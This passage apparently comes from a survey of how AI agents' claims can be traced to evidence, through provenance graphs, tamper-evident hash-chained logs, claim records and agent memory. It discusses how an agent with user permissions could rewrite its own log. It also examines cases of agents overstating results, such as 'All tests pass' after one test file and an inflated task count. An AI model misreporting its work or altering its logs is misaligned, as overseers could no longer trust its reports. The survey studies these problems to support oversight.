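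In the user study, 14 people checked agents' answers to eight questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person used HANSEL for four questions and an ordinary interface with source links for the other four. Both interfaces also offered the full list of the agent's steps. Participants could accept the agent's answer or submit a different one.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, when the participant's answer was correct | 167.7 s | 130.4 s |
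| Correct answers overall | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct answers when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The time saving is unlikely to be due to chance, and participants also reported less effort. The difference in accuracy is four answers out of 56, which could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, people using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer in 9 of 28 cases.

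The rise in confidence is more worrying because it was statistically clear, while the improvement in accuracy wasn't. HANSEL may have made people surer of their answers without making the answers much better. Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants only checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions, then accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were right. People might check even less in everyday use, since the participants knew that a researcher was watching and had instructions to submit correct answers.

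A live page lets users correct a mistake immediately, but it may have changed since the agent visited. If a price has gone up, the user can't tell whether the agent misread the original. A saved copy would show the price the agent saw, but the user couldn't search again from it.

HANSEL is more reliable at exposing an answer with no evidence behind it. When an agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia, it answered from the model's existing knowledge without visiting any pages. In such cases there is no page to reopen, so the user can see at once that the answer needs checking.

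### When a link is missing or wrong

A single missing link between a claim and its evidence can reverse the verdict on whether an agent's run succeeded. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that the agent completed its task and has a model split it into smaller claims. The model attaches steps from the log to each claim and labels them as supporting it, undermining it or leaving it unverified. A model then estimates the probability that each claim is true, and the system multiplies these probabilities to get the probability that the agent succeeded.

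In one run, an agent tried to create a customer-support case, but the system rejected it because its status wasn't allowed. The agent corrected the status and completed the task. The model attached the rejected attempt to the claim that the agent had followed policy, but not the correction. That claim got a probability of 0.10. Two others got 0.95 and 0.93, and the three multiply to about 0.09. The final estimate was 0.08, although the run had succeeded.

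King and colleagues point out that a user could open the cited step, find the correction and overrule the estimate. That works here because the score is low, so the user has a reason to look. If the model had missed a failure that the agent never corrected, the score could have been high, and the user would have had less reason to open the log.

King and colleagues also tested whether the graph itself improved the estimates, and found that it helped little unless the model judged the claims one at a time. The average gap between the stated probability of success and the actual success rate was 0.38 when the model reasoned about the smaller claims without the graph, and 0.35 when it received the finished graph and gave one overall estimate. The gap fell to 0.10 when the system scored each claim separately and multiplied the results. Scoring the claims separately was also better at telling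 successful runs from failed ones than the single estimate made with the graph, but reasoning without the graph was better still.

Spurious links cause problems too. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method for undoing the effects of a false memory by following links from it to everything that depended on it. The method leaves some of the damage in place if a link is missing, and discards sound work if a link is spurious. It uses only links that the agent's software recorded during the run, and doesn't try to infer missing ones from an ordinary log.

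A graph can seem useful even when its links are wrong. Zhao reconstructed links in six collections of agent runs, then predicted which runs had failed from four summary statistics of each graph and the size of the run. He also made fake graphs in which each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but on different ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from the reconstructed graphs scored 0.011 higher than those from the fake graphs in one collection and 0.007 lower in another, and the average difference was almost exactly zero.

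This means that a graph can help predict failure even if its links point to the wrong steps. It doesn't show that the real links were worthless, because two of the four statistics couldn't change when Zhao rewired the graphs. To find out whether the links are right, researchers have to compare them with human labels one by one, as Zhang and colleagues did with pages.

A fixed rule avoids some of these problems because it gives the same result every time. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts a coding agent's final report as grounded if it plainly states the relevant condition and includes a piece of evidence that appeared in the run's output. The rule doesn't establish that the code is correct or verify every claim in the report. If the shop agent had written "All tests pass (7 passed)", its report could satisfy a rule of this kind, since "7 passed" appears in the trace.

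## Recording the links while the agent works

LEDGER reconstructs many of its links from the session transcript. Other systems record links while the agent works, either by logging each step's inputs and outputs or by requiring the agent to name its evidence when it writes a claim.

### What PROV and PROV-AGENT record

Many of these systems start from PROV, a standard published by the World Wide Web Consortium in 2013 for recording where something came from and through which steps. PROV has three basic classes. An *entity* is a piece of data, such as a file. An *activity* is a process, such as a test run. An *agent* is the person or program, of any kind, responsible for an activity. Fixed relations connect them. In the shop task, the test run on line 7 `used` the file `export.py`, the output "7 passed" `wasGeneratedBy` the test run, and the run `wasAssociatedWith` the shop agent.

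*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV standard to language models. It adds AI agents as a special case of PROV's agents and treats each tool call and model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a particular model with its settings, and it generates a reply. If a tool relied on that reply, the graph links the tool call to the model call with the relation `wasInformedBy`.

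To capture all this, a developer adds one line of code above each tool's function. Whenever the tool runs, the software saves its inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the model saves the prompts and replies. If the developer forgets to add the line for a tool, the graph will have a gap.

Souza and colleagues apply the system to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model predicts how different settings would affect the next one, another program scores the predictions, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses a setting. Each choice affects the next, so one mistake can spread through a print that can have thousands of layers. An engineer who finds a bad layer can follow the graph back to the scores, the prompt and the earlier choices. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and Souza and colleagues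 call their evaluation preliminary.

The graph doesn't show whether a choice was right. Suppose option 3 had the best score, but the model's reply incorrectly named option 2. The graph would still contain the scores, prompt, reply and decision, connected as they would be after a correct choice. Rasheed and colleagues make this objection to PROV in general. PROV records how a system produced an output, but it has no relation for evidence that makes a claim correct. The engineer can still find the mistake by reading the scores, which the graph makes much easier to locate.

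### Requiring evidence for every sentence

*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write this missing link itself. The model answers questions about images using seven tools, including ones that read text in a picture, count objects and search the web. With each sentence of its answer, it records a tool call, the evidence in that call's output and the sentence's relation to that evidence. The relation is *quotation* if the sentence repeats the evidence, *compression* if it condenses the evidence faithfully, and *inference* if it draws a conclusion from it.

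TRACER doesn't handle coding tasks, but a record in its format for the shop agent's last sentence might look like this:

```
sentence    4, "All tests pass."
tool call   Shell_7
evidence    "7 passed"
relation    compression
```

A verifier first checks that the output has the right format and that each sentence has at least one record. It then gives every record three marks of 0 or 1 and multiplies them:

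Validity = call exists × evidence is genuine × relation holds

The record above would score 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The call is in the trace and returned "7 passed", but "All tests pass" doesn't faithfully summarize a result from one test file. Ordinary software could do the first two checks using the trace. The third takes judgement, and Yu and colleagues use a language model for it.

They also use the records to train the model. Its reward for an answer is:

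Reward = correct × traceable × (w₀ + w₁ × cited calls ÷ all calls)

"Correct" is 1 if the final answer is right, and "traceable" is 1 if every record passes every check. The two weights, w₀ and w₁, set how much the reward depends on the model citing the calls it makes. A single invalid record reduces the reward to zero, even if the answer is right.

To get examples for training and testing, Yu and colleagues had a model write such records for existing tool runs. They kept 14,183 of 23,655 and used 10,470 of those for training. To test whether the cited evidence has any influence, one filter hides it, re-evaluates the answer, and discards the record if neither the answer nor the record changes. This probably removes some good citations, because a claim with two independent sources may stay the same when either one is hidden. The filter tests these prepared examples, not the finished model's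 own answers, so it doesn't show that the model uses the evidence it cites.

The results for one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 2,550 test questions were:

| Training | Correct answers | Tool calls | F1 of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 5,580 | – |
| Tool use | 70.9% | 4,949 | – |
| Tool use with records | 73.6% | 4,034 | 70.7% |
| Tool use with records, then the reward | 78.2% | 3,486 | 90.5% |

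Yu and colleagues emphasise the final version's lead of 23.8 percentage points over Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools, which isn't very informative because Gemini is an older model with no training on these tasks. Most of the small model's improvement came from ordinary training in tool use. The records and the reward together added 7.3 points. Removing either the traceability requirement or the incentive to cite calls eliminated most of the gain from the last stage, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain that gain.

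The reward could also discourage calls that would be useful to an inspector. None of the three relations covers evidence against the answer, and every call that the model doesn't cite lowers its reward. The reward would therefore penalise a second search that contradicts the first. It would also penalise the shop agent's discovery of `dashboard.py`, because no sentence in the agent's report rests on that file.

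Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a valid record doesn't prove that the model used the evidence. The model still declares the link itself, though a verifier checks it. The answers averaged only 2.4 sentences, so the results don't show how well the method would work for a long report.

### A separate record for each claim

A sentence in a research paper may go through many drafts, and a number in it may reappear in the abstract and a table. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each claim its own permanent record, separate from any draft. The claim can then be kept, revised or rejected in later drafts, and its history remains in the log.

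Their main example is a draft in which an agent writes that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, while the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. They don't give the log's figure. In a second example, a draft reports a score of 87.4 where the results file has 84.7. The two fit together if an older method scored 83.2, because the claimed gain is then 4.2 points and the real one 1.5. With those numbers, the fields for the claim are:

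| Field | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `i_claim` | A fixed name that later drafts and verdicts can refer to |
| Kind | claim | The type of object, since drafts, logs and figures have records too |
| Text | "The new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points" | The exact claim |
| Parent | `i_draft` | The draft that contained the sentence |
| Evidence | `i_exp` | The experiment log that the claim relies on |
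| Locator | Accuracy row of the results table | The place in the log to look |
| Extracted value | 84.7, against 83.2 for the older method | What that row contains |
| Evaluator | `claim_numeric_checker`, with its version | Who or what checked the claim |
| Verdict | unsupported | The result of the check |
| Reason | `evidence_mismatch`: 4.2 claimed, 1.5 found | Why the claim failed |

The record also holds the run it belongs to, the time of creation and a code computed from the text, which exposes later changes. Yin and colleagues store the verdict and the link to the evidence as separate records that point to the claim. A later checker can therefore disagree without overwriting the earlier verdict. (Their list of verdicts also includes "contradicted", which seems to fit this case better, since the log rules the figure out.)

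The parent and the evidence have separate fields because the text a sentence comes from may not be what justifies it. Here, the sentence came from the draft, but only the experiment log could justify it. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between Derive and Support. Yin and colleagues also describe how to convert their records to PROV, with claims and drafts as entities and extraction and checking as activities. The links to evidence and the checkers' versions need extra fields because PROV's standard relations would not preserve their meaning.

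The check doesn't detect a locator that points to the wrong row. If the results table also had a row for accuracy on the training data, and that row contained 87.4, a claim linked to it by mistake would pass because the arithmetic would be right. A reviewer therefore still has to look at the row. A claim such as "the new method is more robust" would be harder to check, since there may be no row to compare it with.

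Two of the proposed rules help reviewers notice what a report leaves out. Every claim in the final report must have a link to evidence, a failed check, or a label saying it is unsupported, so a reviewer can list the weak claims without reading the whole log. The log must also keep rejected candidates and failed experiments. If a report covers only the best of 20 experiments, a reader could then find the other 19 in the log.

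Yin and colleagues propose this but haven't tested it. They suggest comparing how long reviewers with these records and reviewers without them take to find unsupported claims. They think the hardest open question is how finely to divide the work. A paragraph might contain one claim or ten, and someone would have to write and check a record for each.

### Measuring how easy a report is to check

Rasheed and colleagues propose a test for such records. They call a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with much less effort than it took to produce them, and without repeating experiments or reconstructing the reasoning from logs. Besides coverage and soundness, they define two measures:

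- Contradiction transparency = conflicts in the evidence that the report discloses ÷ all conflicts in the evidence
- Audit effort = average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, given its links and the cited sources

The paper illustrates the measures with an invented report on whether language models answer more accurately when they can look up documents. The report makes three claims from four sources. One claim can be traced to a source, giving a coverage score of 0.33. One of the four citations supports its claim, giving a soundness score of 0.25. The report mentions neither of two conflicts, so it scores 0 for contradiction transparency. A second version with explicit links scores 1 on all three measures. The example shows how the scores are calculated, but not how real agents would score or whether explicit links would raise their scores.

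Soundness seems to be a problem in practice. Rasheed and colleagues cite *DeepTRACE*, an audit of research agents that found 40% to 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system.

Contradiction transparency would be difficult to measure, because somebody would first have to find every conflict in the evidence, which could take as much reading as the research did. If an agent collected only sources that agree, it would have no conflicts to disclose and the formula would divide by zero. The definition counts conflicts between two sources, but the example counts conflicts between a source and a claim, so anyone applying the measure would have to choose one.

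Audit effort is the measure closest to what an inspector cares about, but measuring it takes experts' time. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources behind a claim as a quick substitute. The count could mislead, because an agent that left half of its steps out of the record would appear easier to check.

They also argue for checking claims while the agent writes and blocking unverified ones from the report. A later check can't recover unrecorded reasoning, and by then other conclusions may depend on any mistake it finds.

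### Direct results and interpretations in Kosmos

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe Kosmos, a system designed to link every statement in its reports to its source. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research question. For up to 12 hours, Kosmos runs agents that analyse the data or search the literature, and it collects summaries of their results in a shared store. It then writes three or four reports, citing either a publication or a notebook (a file containing code and its output) for each statement. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, so readers depend heavily on these links to find the relevant material.

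To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Scientists tried to confirm each statement through their own analysis or literature search, then marked it as supported or refuted. The paper gives the results as percentages, and only one set of counts fits them:

| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
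| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations fared worse. If the statements were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. But 19 interpretations from three reports are too few to pin down their accuracy rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. Scientists also disagree about interpretations more than about calculations, so some of the eight refuted ones may be matters of dispute.

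One Kosmos run illustrates the difference. It analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose body temperature had dropped, using data that a human team had already studied. For the 15 most affected chemicals, its estimates of the changes matched the team's almost exactly. Kosmos also concluded that the brain cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making more from scratch, because the products didn't rise and fall with the raw materials. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data couldn't settle this, because it contained only the amount of each chemical, and a firm conclusion would have required measuring how fast the cells made them. The notebook could be correct that the products and raw materials weren't correlated, and a link to it would be genuine, but the conclusion would still go beyond the evidence.

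The graders couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so the 79.4% measures whether the statements were accurate, not whether the cited evidence supported them. It does show that about a fifth of the statements in a report can be wrong even when every statement has a citation. Mitchener and several of his co-authors work for Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos, and they chose the three reports.

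### A log outside the agent's control

A link is also less useful if the record it points to could have changed. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer and keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. The surrounding software logs every tool call, and the agent has no tool for writing to that log. Brueckner and colleagues reason that a record the agent could write wouldn't be evidence about the agent.

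For each tool call, a log line records the tool, its inputs, the time, the model and the files the call read or wrote. The software also uses SHA-256, a standard method, to compute a short code, or fingerprint, from each file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different fingerprint.

Suppose that in the shop task, the agent had written the notebook entry "The export tests pass" after line 7, citing `export.py`. The agent's edit to that file on line 10 would have changed its fingerprint, and the software would have flagged the citation as stale. The flag would mean that the entry describes an earlier version of the file, not that the tests now fail.

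The log also labels each link by how it was established. A link is "observed" when a tool names the file it opens. For a shell command, the software compares the project's files before and after, and labels the link "inferred" if another step could have made the same change. A link is "declared" when its only source is the model's output, and the software never replaces that label with a stronger one. These labels resemble the three origins that Wang and colleagues distinguish. A before-and-after comparison finds files that a command changed, but not files it only read. In the shop task, a reader would therefore have to work out from the order of the edits which version of `export.py` the tests had used.

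The notebook is less reliable than the log. The agent can mark an observation as supporting or refuting a hypothesis, and the notebook then shows the hypothesis's status based only on the latest mark. One weak observation could therefore override several strong ones, although the earlier entries would remain visible.

The log doesn't record the versions of the software libraries or the random seeds (starting values for random numbers), and Brueckner and colleagues call this the largest gap in the system. In a study they cite, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) tried to rerun 10,388 notebooks from biomedical papers after installing the software each one listed. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 of those gave the original results. Missing software libraries were the most common cause of failure.

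Brueckner and colleagues also compared their assistant, K-Dense BYOK, with two commercial platforms on 20 research tasks. A language model judged whether others could rerun and trace the work. It gave K-Dense BYOK 64.5% of the available points and the other two 38.3% and 26.0%. All the authors work for K-Dense, which ran the evaluation. The judge scored the files that the agent delivered, not the log, so the result is not evidence that the log helps anyone find a mistake.

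The agent could probably alter the log, because it can run shell commands with the user's permissions and the log is a plain-text file in the project folder. The paper's title describes the notebook as "hash-chained", which would mean a further safeguard connects each line to the one before, but the paper's sections on the log and the notebook explain only the file fingerprints.

### A hash chain on three log lines

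In a hash chain, the software computes a code for each line from that line's content and the previous line's code:

codeᵢ = H(codeᵢ₋₁, contentᵢ)

H is a method such as SHA-256. Here are lines 5 to 7 of the shop trace in this form, with invented four-character codes in place of the real ones, which have 64 characters:

```
line  previous  content                            code
5     c310      run pytest -> 1 failed, 6 passed   a41f
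6     a41f      edit reports/export.py -> ok       7c09
7     7c09      run pytest -> 7 passed             e2d6
```

Suppose someone changes line 5 to "7 passed" to hide the failed test. A checker who recomputes the code for line 5 now gets 90be, which doesn't match the stored a41f. If the person also replaces the stored code with 90be, it won't match line 6, which still contains a41f as the code for the previous line. Deleting line 5 causes a similar mismatch, because line 6 then refers to a code that no longer exists.

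Someone who can rewrite the whole file can get around this by recomputing every later code. One defence is to include a secret key in the calculation. *Tamper-evident hash chain*, the documentation for an audit-log product, describes a design that keeps the key outside the database, so someone who can edit only the database can't produce valid codes. This helps only if the agent can't read the key either, and an agent with the user's permissions might be able to.

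The other defence is a witness, a person or service outside the system that regularly saves the latest code. If the witness has saved e2d6 for line 7, and line 7 later has a different code, someone has rewritten the log. A witness can also reveal that someone has deleted line 7, which the chain can't show by itself because lines 5 and 6 still fit together. *arcaeon ledger*, the documentation for another logging tool, lists such deletions among the limits of its own chain and recommends a witness for that reason. Lines added since the witness last saved a code remain unprotected.

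A chain can break without tampering. The developers of *waxseal*, a logging library for agents, describe a system that began to include more fields in its codes without marking which lines followed the old rule. Every older line then failed the check, although nobody had altered them.

Neither a chain nor a witness that stores only codes can show that the log is complete. If the scaffold had never logged the failed test on line 5, line 6 would contain the code of line 4, and the codes would still match. K-Dense BYOK's log has such gaps. It doesn't cover work sent to rented computers, and it can miss files written by a very quick command at the start of a session.

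To find an event missing from the trace, an inspector needs an outside record of what happened. GitHub, for example, records when the shop agent opened pull request 41, so the inspector would notice if the trace left out that command. The model's provider could also have a count of calls to the model. But the failed test ran only on the agent's own machine, so there may be no outside record of it.

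A chain also protects false claims from alteration, just as it does true ones. If the shop agent's report were the next line in the log, the chain would preserve both "7 passed" and "All tests pass" exactly. A checker could confirm that nobody had altered either line, but would still have to read the test command to see that it covered only one file.

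## Summaries that become an agent's memory

A hash chain can keep the line "7 passed" intact, but later agents may never read it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on a long project it often works from summaries of earlier work. If one of those summaries includes "All tests pass", the next agent may treat it as fact.

| Kind of summary | What it stands in for | Who works from it |
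|---|---|---|
| Compaction | The earlier part of a session | The same agent, later in the session |
| Progress note | A finished session | The agent in the next session |
| Sub-agent's report | Another agent's work on part of the task | The agent that delegated it |
| Memory item | One fact or lesson from a session | Agents in any later session |

### Where the link is lost

Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the agent can keep working. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the agent pausing while a model summarises the conversation so far, then continuing from the summary. Claude Code and Codex both do this, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026). Agents often compact well before the context window is full, because models become less accurate as the text gets longer.

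Suppose the shop agent compacts its conversation just after line 7. The conversation contains the test command, which names one file, and the output "7 passed". The summary might read "Converted order times to the shop's time zone; tests pass", which omits that the command named only one file. The model that wrote the summary could have cited the command and its output, but the agent that continues has only the summary. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) points out that nobody can detect such errors from the compacted context alone. The full log may still be on disk, but the summary doesn't show which line to open. At the next compaction, a model will summarise this summary instead of the original command and output.

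The other kinds of summary usually lose the link at the same point, when a model turns a record into a sentence. For example, a sub-agent may return its conclusion without the tool calls behind it. Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that if an agent stores a memory item without its source, a later check can examine only the item's wording.

### A wrong count in a state file

Yang and colleagues describe a small mistake that got into a project's records this way. An agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, but the folder contained only 10. (The agent may have counted the new files twice, but this is a guess.) The wrong number also went into `STATE.md`, which stayed in the project after the conversation ended.

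When the user questioned the jump, the agent listed the folder, found ten files and corrected `STATE.md`. The correction still had to go through a pull request before the user could pull it from the main branch. The user may have noticed the mistake only because the report gave the old number beside the new one. An agent that later opened `STATE.md` and saw only "14" would have had no reason to recount.

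Yang and colleagues recommend that progress notes give each established result with its evidence and list unfinished checks separately. For the to-do count, the evidence could be the folder's name and the commit. They haven't tested this recommendation, and they leave it to future studies to measure how often a false claim spreads from one agent's notes into another's work.

### What compaction loses

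Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from summarizing in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the same point with only the summary and the original instructions, and could take no more steps than the successful run had taken from there.

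Across 12 models that wrote the summaries, the agents completed 56.7% of the tasks on average. With the best, Claude Opus 5, they completed 68.5%. The results depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Point of compaction | Web search | Coding | Coding, with no history or summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A coding agent leaves much of its progress in files, which the agent that continues the work can reread. A search agent's evidence is mostly in the conversation, so it can lose more as the search goes on. This suggests that files can partly make up for a poor summary, though they don't show everything the agent needs to know, such as which alternatives it had already rejected.

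These percentages probably overstate the loss in ordinary use. The coding histories averaged only 2,300 to 5,500 tokens (pieces of words), and the model had to compact each one into a few hundred. A real agent would not have needed to compact histories that short. The limit on steps was also strict, because even an agent with the full history might sometimes take a few more steps than the original run.

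The kinds of mistake may generalize better than the percentages. Chen and colleagues compared the summaries with the histories in failed runs. The summary had presented an unsettled finding as settled in 57% of the runs where the agent gave up or finished too early, and in 46% of the runs where it ran out of steps. The agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when a summary left out something critical.

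### Plans that look like facts

A summary may also contain things that no tool returned. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) found instructions to include decisions or next steps in 21 of the 29 compaction prompts they collected from widely used agent systems. They then ran an agent three times on each of 90 tasks in the AppWorld benchmark of simulated apps. A second model judged whether each entry in the agent's summaries had a source in either a tool's output or the previous summary. It found no source for 67.7% of the open to-dos, compared with 3.4% of the entries that recorded exact identifiers.

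The 67.7% isn't an error rate, because an entry could fail without being wrong. A to-do is a plan, so it often won't appear in a tool's output. The user's instructions didn't count as a source, so an entry could correctly repeat a request and still fail. Min and Chen also describe the figure as an upper bound, because the judge tended to miss sources. But an entry passed if it came from the previous summary, so a mistake in one summary could count as supported in the next.

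An agent may mistakenly treat a plan in its summary as settled. In one task, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary included a to-do to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent was following a specific summary entry when it took the step that caused the failure. Of those entries, 22 had no tool output behind them and three contradicted a tool output. Agents presumably follow their summaries in successful runs too, so this doesn't show that the entries caused the failures. A better test is to remove unsourced entries. When Min and Chen did this, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. They had to repeat the deletion at every compaction,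 because each new summary contained about four unsourced decisions or to-dos, most of them newly written.

### A review comment that becomes a rule

A memory item can last for months, during which the code may change. Suppose the shop agent has a memory that later sessions can read, and that it opened its pull request on 4 February 2026. After dealing with the reviewer's comment about times without a time zone, it stores this:

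```
Times without a time zone are in UTC. Convert them before use,
or the code will crash.
```

The comment was about older orders in one function, but the stored rule covers every time value in the project. The rule also repeats the reviewer's mistaken claim that the code would crash in Python.

In March, a developer adds a time zone to all the old orders and changes the shop's software so that nobody can save an order without one. The check that the agent added to `month_of` now has no effect. It does no harm, so the developer leaves it there, and the rule stays in memory too.

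In April, the owner asks for a monthly report on deliveries. The supplier's times have no time zone because they are all in Chicago time. A new session reads the rule, treats the times as UTC and converts them to Chicago time. A delivery at 04:00 on 1 May becomes 23:00 on 30 April and counts towards the wrong month, much like the fault the owner first reported.

A reviewer who knows the rule might approve the new code because it complies. An agent that later looks for evidence of the rule will find two files that follow it, but one follows it only because of the rule.

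### What the memory item must hold

The April session could have checked the rule if the first agent had stored this instead:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | In `month_of`, treat order times without a time zone as UTC |
| Comment | A link to the automatic reviewer's comment on pull request 41, and its exact words |
| Revision | The first version of the fix; the reviewer didn't see the second |
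| Scope | Older orders in `reports/export.py` |
| Date | 4 February 2026 |
| Origin | The agent's inference from one comment, which no person confirmed |
| Invalidated by | Every stored order having a time zone |

The scope alone might have prevented the April mistake, because a delivery isn't an order. The comment's exact words would let an agent test the claim about Python with a single command. The date shows the rule is two months old, but an old rule can still be right, so the item also needs the condition that would invalidate it. Here, software could test that condition by counting the orders without a time zone, and repeat the count whenever the order code changes.

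An agent can write down such a condition only if it knows why the rule holds. Some rules may have no test the agent can run. For example, a team's preference for short functions ends when the team changes its mind, so the item would have to name someone who can confirm that the preference still holds.

Wang and colleagues would also record which agent wrote the item, how it transformed the source, how confident it was and what it later revised. They would log each retrieval too, including the query that returned the item and the claims, tool calls and later memories it affected. If somebody discovered the faulty rule in June, they could use this log to find the delivery report. Without it, they would have to search the project for code that might have followed the rule.

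Knowing the source also helps with security. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which false memories planted through web pages or documents affected later sessions. An agent could trust a rule from an unknown web page less than one from the project's owner.

None of the surveyed memory systems fully handles conflicting information or checks items against their evidence. Some security tools do both by tracking how information flows through a run. But these tools record how the current run uses an item rather than the item's own history, and they don't keep that record after the session ends.

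### Copilot's code citations

GitHub Copilot stores part of this record. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes memory items with a subject, a fact, citations to lines of code and a reason. In its example, Copilot's code reviewer examines a pull request that updates a version number in three files, then stores the fact that the three numbers must match and cites the line in each file.

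When a new session starts, the software adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt and instructs the agent to check the lines a memory cites before using it. If the code contradicts the memory, the agent should store a corrected version. If the memory is accurate and useful, the agent should store it again with a new date. Memories expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's announcement of the public preview.

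Checking a memory just before using it is a sensible way to deal with changing code, and GitHub says it adds no significant delay. But the example item doesn't name the pull request it came from or anyone who decided that the numbers must match. The check can confirm only that the three lines still agree, and doesn't show whether they have to. It could also approve the shop's faulty rule, because a citation to `month_of` would lead to a line that still treats times as UTC. The 28-day limit would have removed the rule in early March, unless an agent had used it and stored it again.

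GitHub tested the check by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently found and corrected them, but doesn't say how many cases there were. These are also the kind of memories that a check against the code is best suited to catch.

GitHub then compared Copilot with and without memory in real use. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without it. Positive feedback on review comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. Both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. Memory helped by these measures, but the comparison doesn't show whether the citations did. To find out, GitHub would have to compare the same memories with and without the check.

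### Errors that survive rewriting and deletion

Agents can also rewrite their memories as they learn, and each rewrite can remove more of the original detail. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory. The model updated its written lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, its accuracy on those puzzles had fallen from 100% to 52.6%. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

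Choosing puzzles that the model had already solved may have exaggerated the drop, since the model might not solve them all again even without memory. In a more informative repeat with 33 puzzles and ten runs, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

In another experiment, the researchers changed what the model could do when it updated its memory:

| Memory | Accuracy |
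|---|---|
| Rewrites old lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but doesn't rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

None of the lessons worked as well as the records they came from. One reason is that lessons can leave out the conditions under which they apply, as the shop's rule did. The experiments measured success on puzzles, so they support keeping the original records but don't test whether links to those records help.

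Deleting a faulty lesson may not remove the error either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) explain in *More Memory, Worse Agents* how it can return. An agent follows a faulty rule, its log records the resulting actions, and a model later derives a similar rule from that log, even if somebody has since deleted the original. A model could derive the shop's rule again from the delivery report in this way.

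The researchers compared agents that stored the guidance they wrote for each task with agents that used it once and discarded it. Discarding it raised the success rate in all four settings, by between 3.3 and 28.0 percentage points. They also found that faulty rules were associated with earlier faulty rules, but this doesn't establish that one faulty rule leading to another caused the difference in success.

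Original records can spread errors too. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, added noise to the past runs that a driving agent used as examples, and the agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs. A complete record of a mistake is useful to someone inspecting the agent's work, but an agent may copy the mistake unless it is marked as one.

### The cost of keeping the sources

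The text of a log takes up little space. The longest runs in *CompAct-Bench*, which were office tasks, averaged about 123,000 tokens, or roughly half a megabyte of text. But an agent that loaded every earlier run would soon fill its context window, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that agents can't rely on full histories forever. With a link to the log, the agent can leave it on disk and open only the part it needs. Checking a claim may also require the old files, data and software, which can take up far more space than the log.

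Privacy is a harder problem. A log can contain anything a tool returned, which for the shop might include customers' names and addresses. Automatic redaction, which SWE-chat used, reduces the risk but can also remove evidence. If the shop removed the order's details from its log, an inspector might be unable to confirm which month the order belonged to.

Users also may not know what an agent has stored. Copilot's memory has been on by default for individual Pro and Pro+ subscribers since GitHub's announcement in March 2026. It keeps facts about repositories in the cloud, although VS Code's documentation describes an experimental option to store them with the project's files. GitHub lets people use these memories only if they can read the repository. A link from a memory to a customer's complaint would need stricter limits, because not everyone who can read the code should see the complaint.

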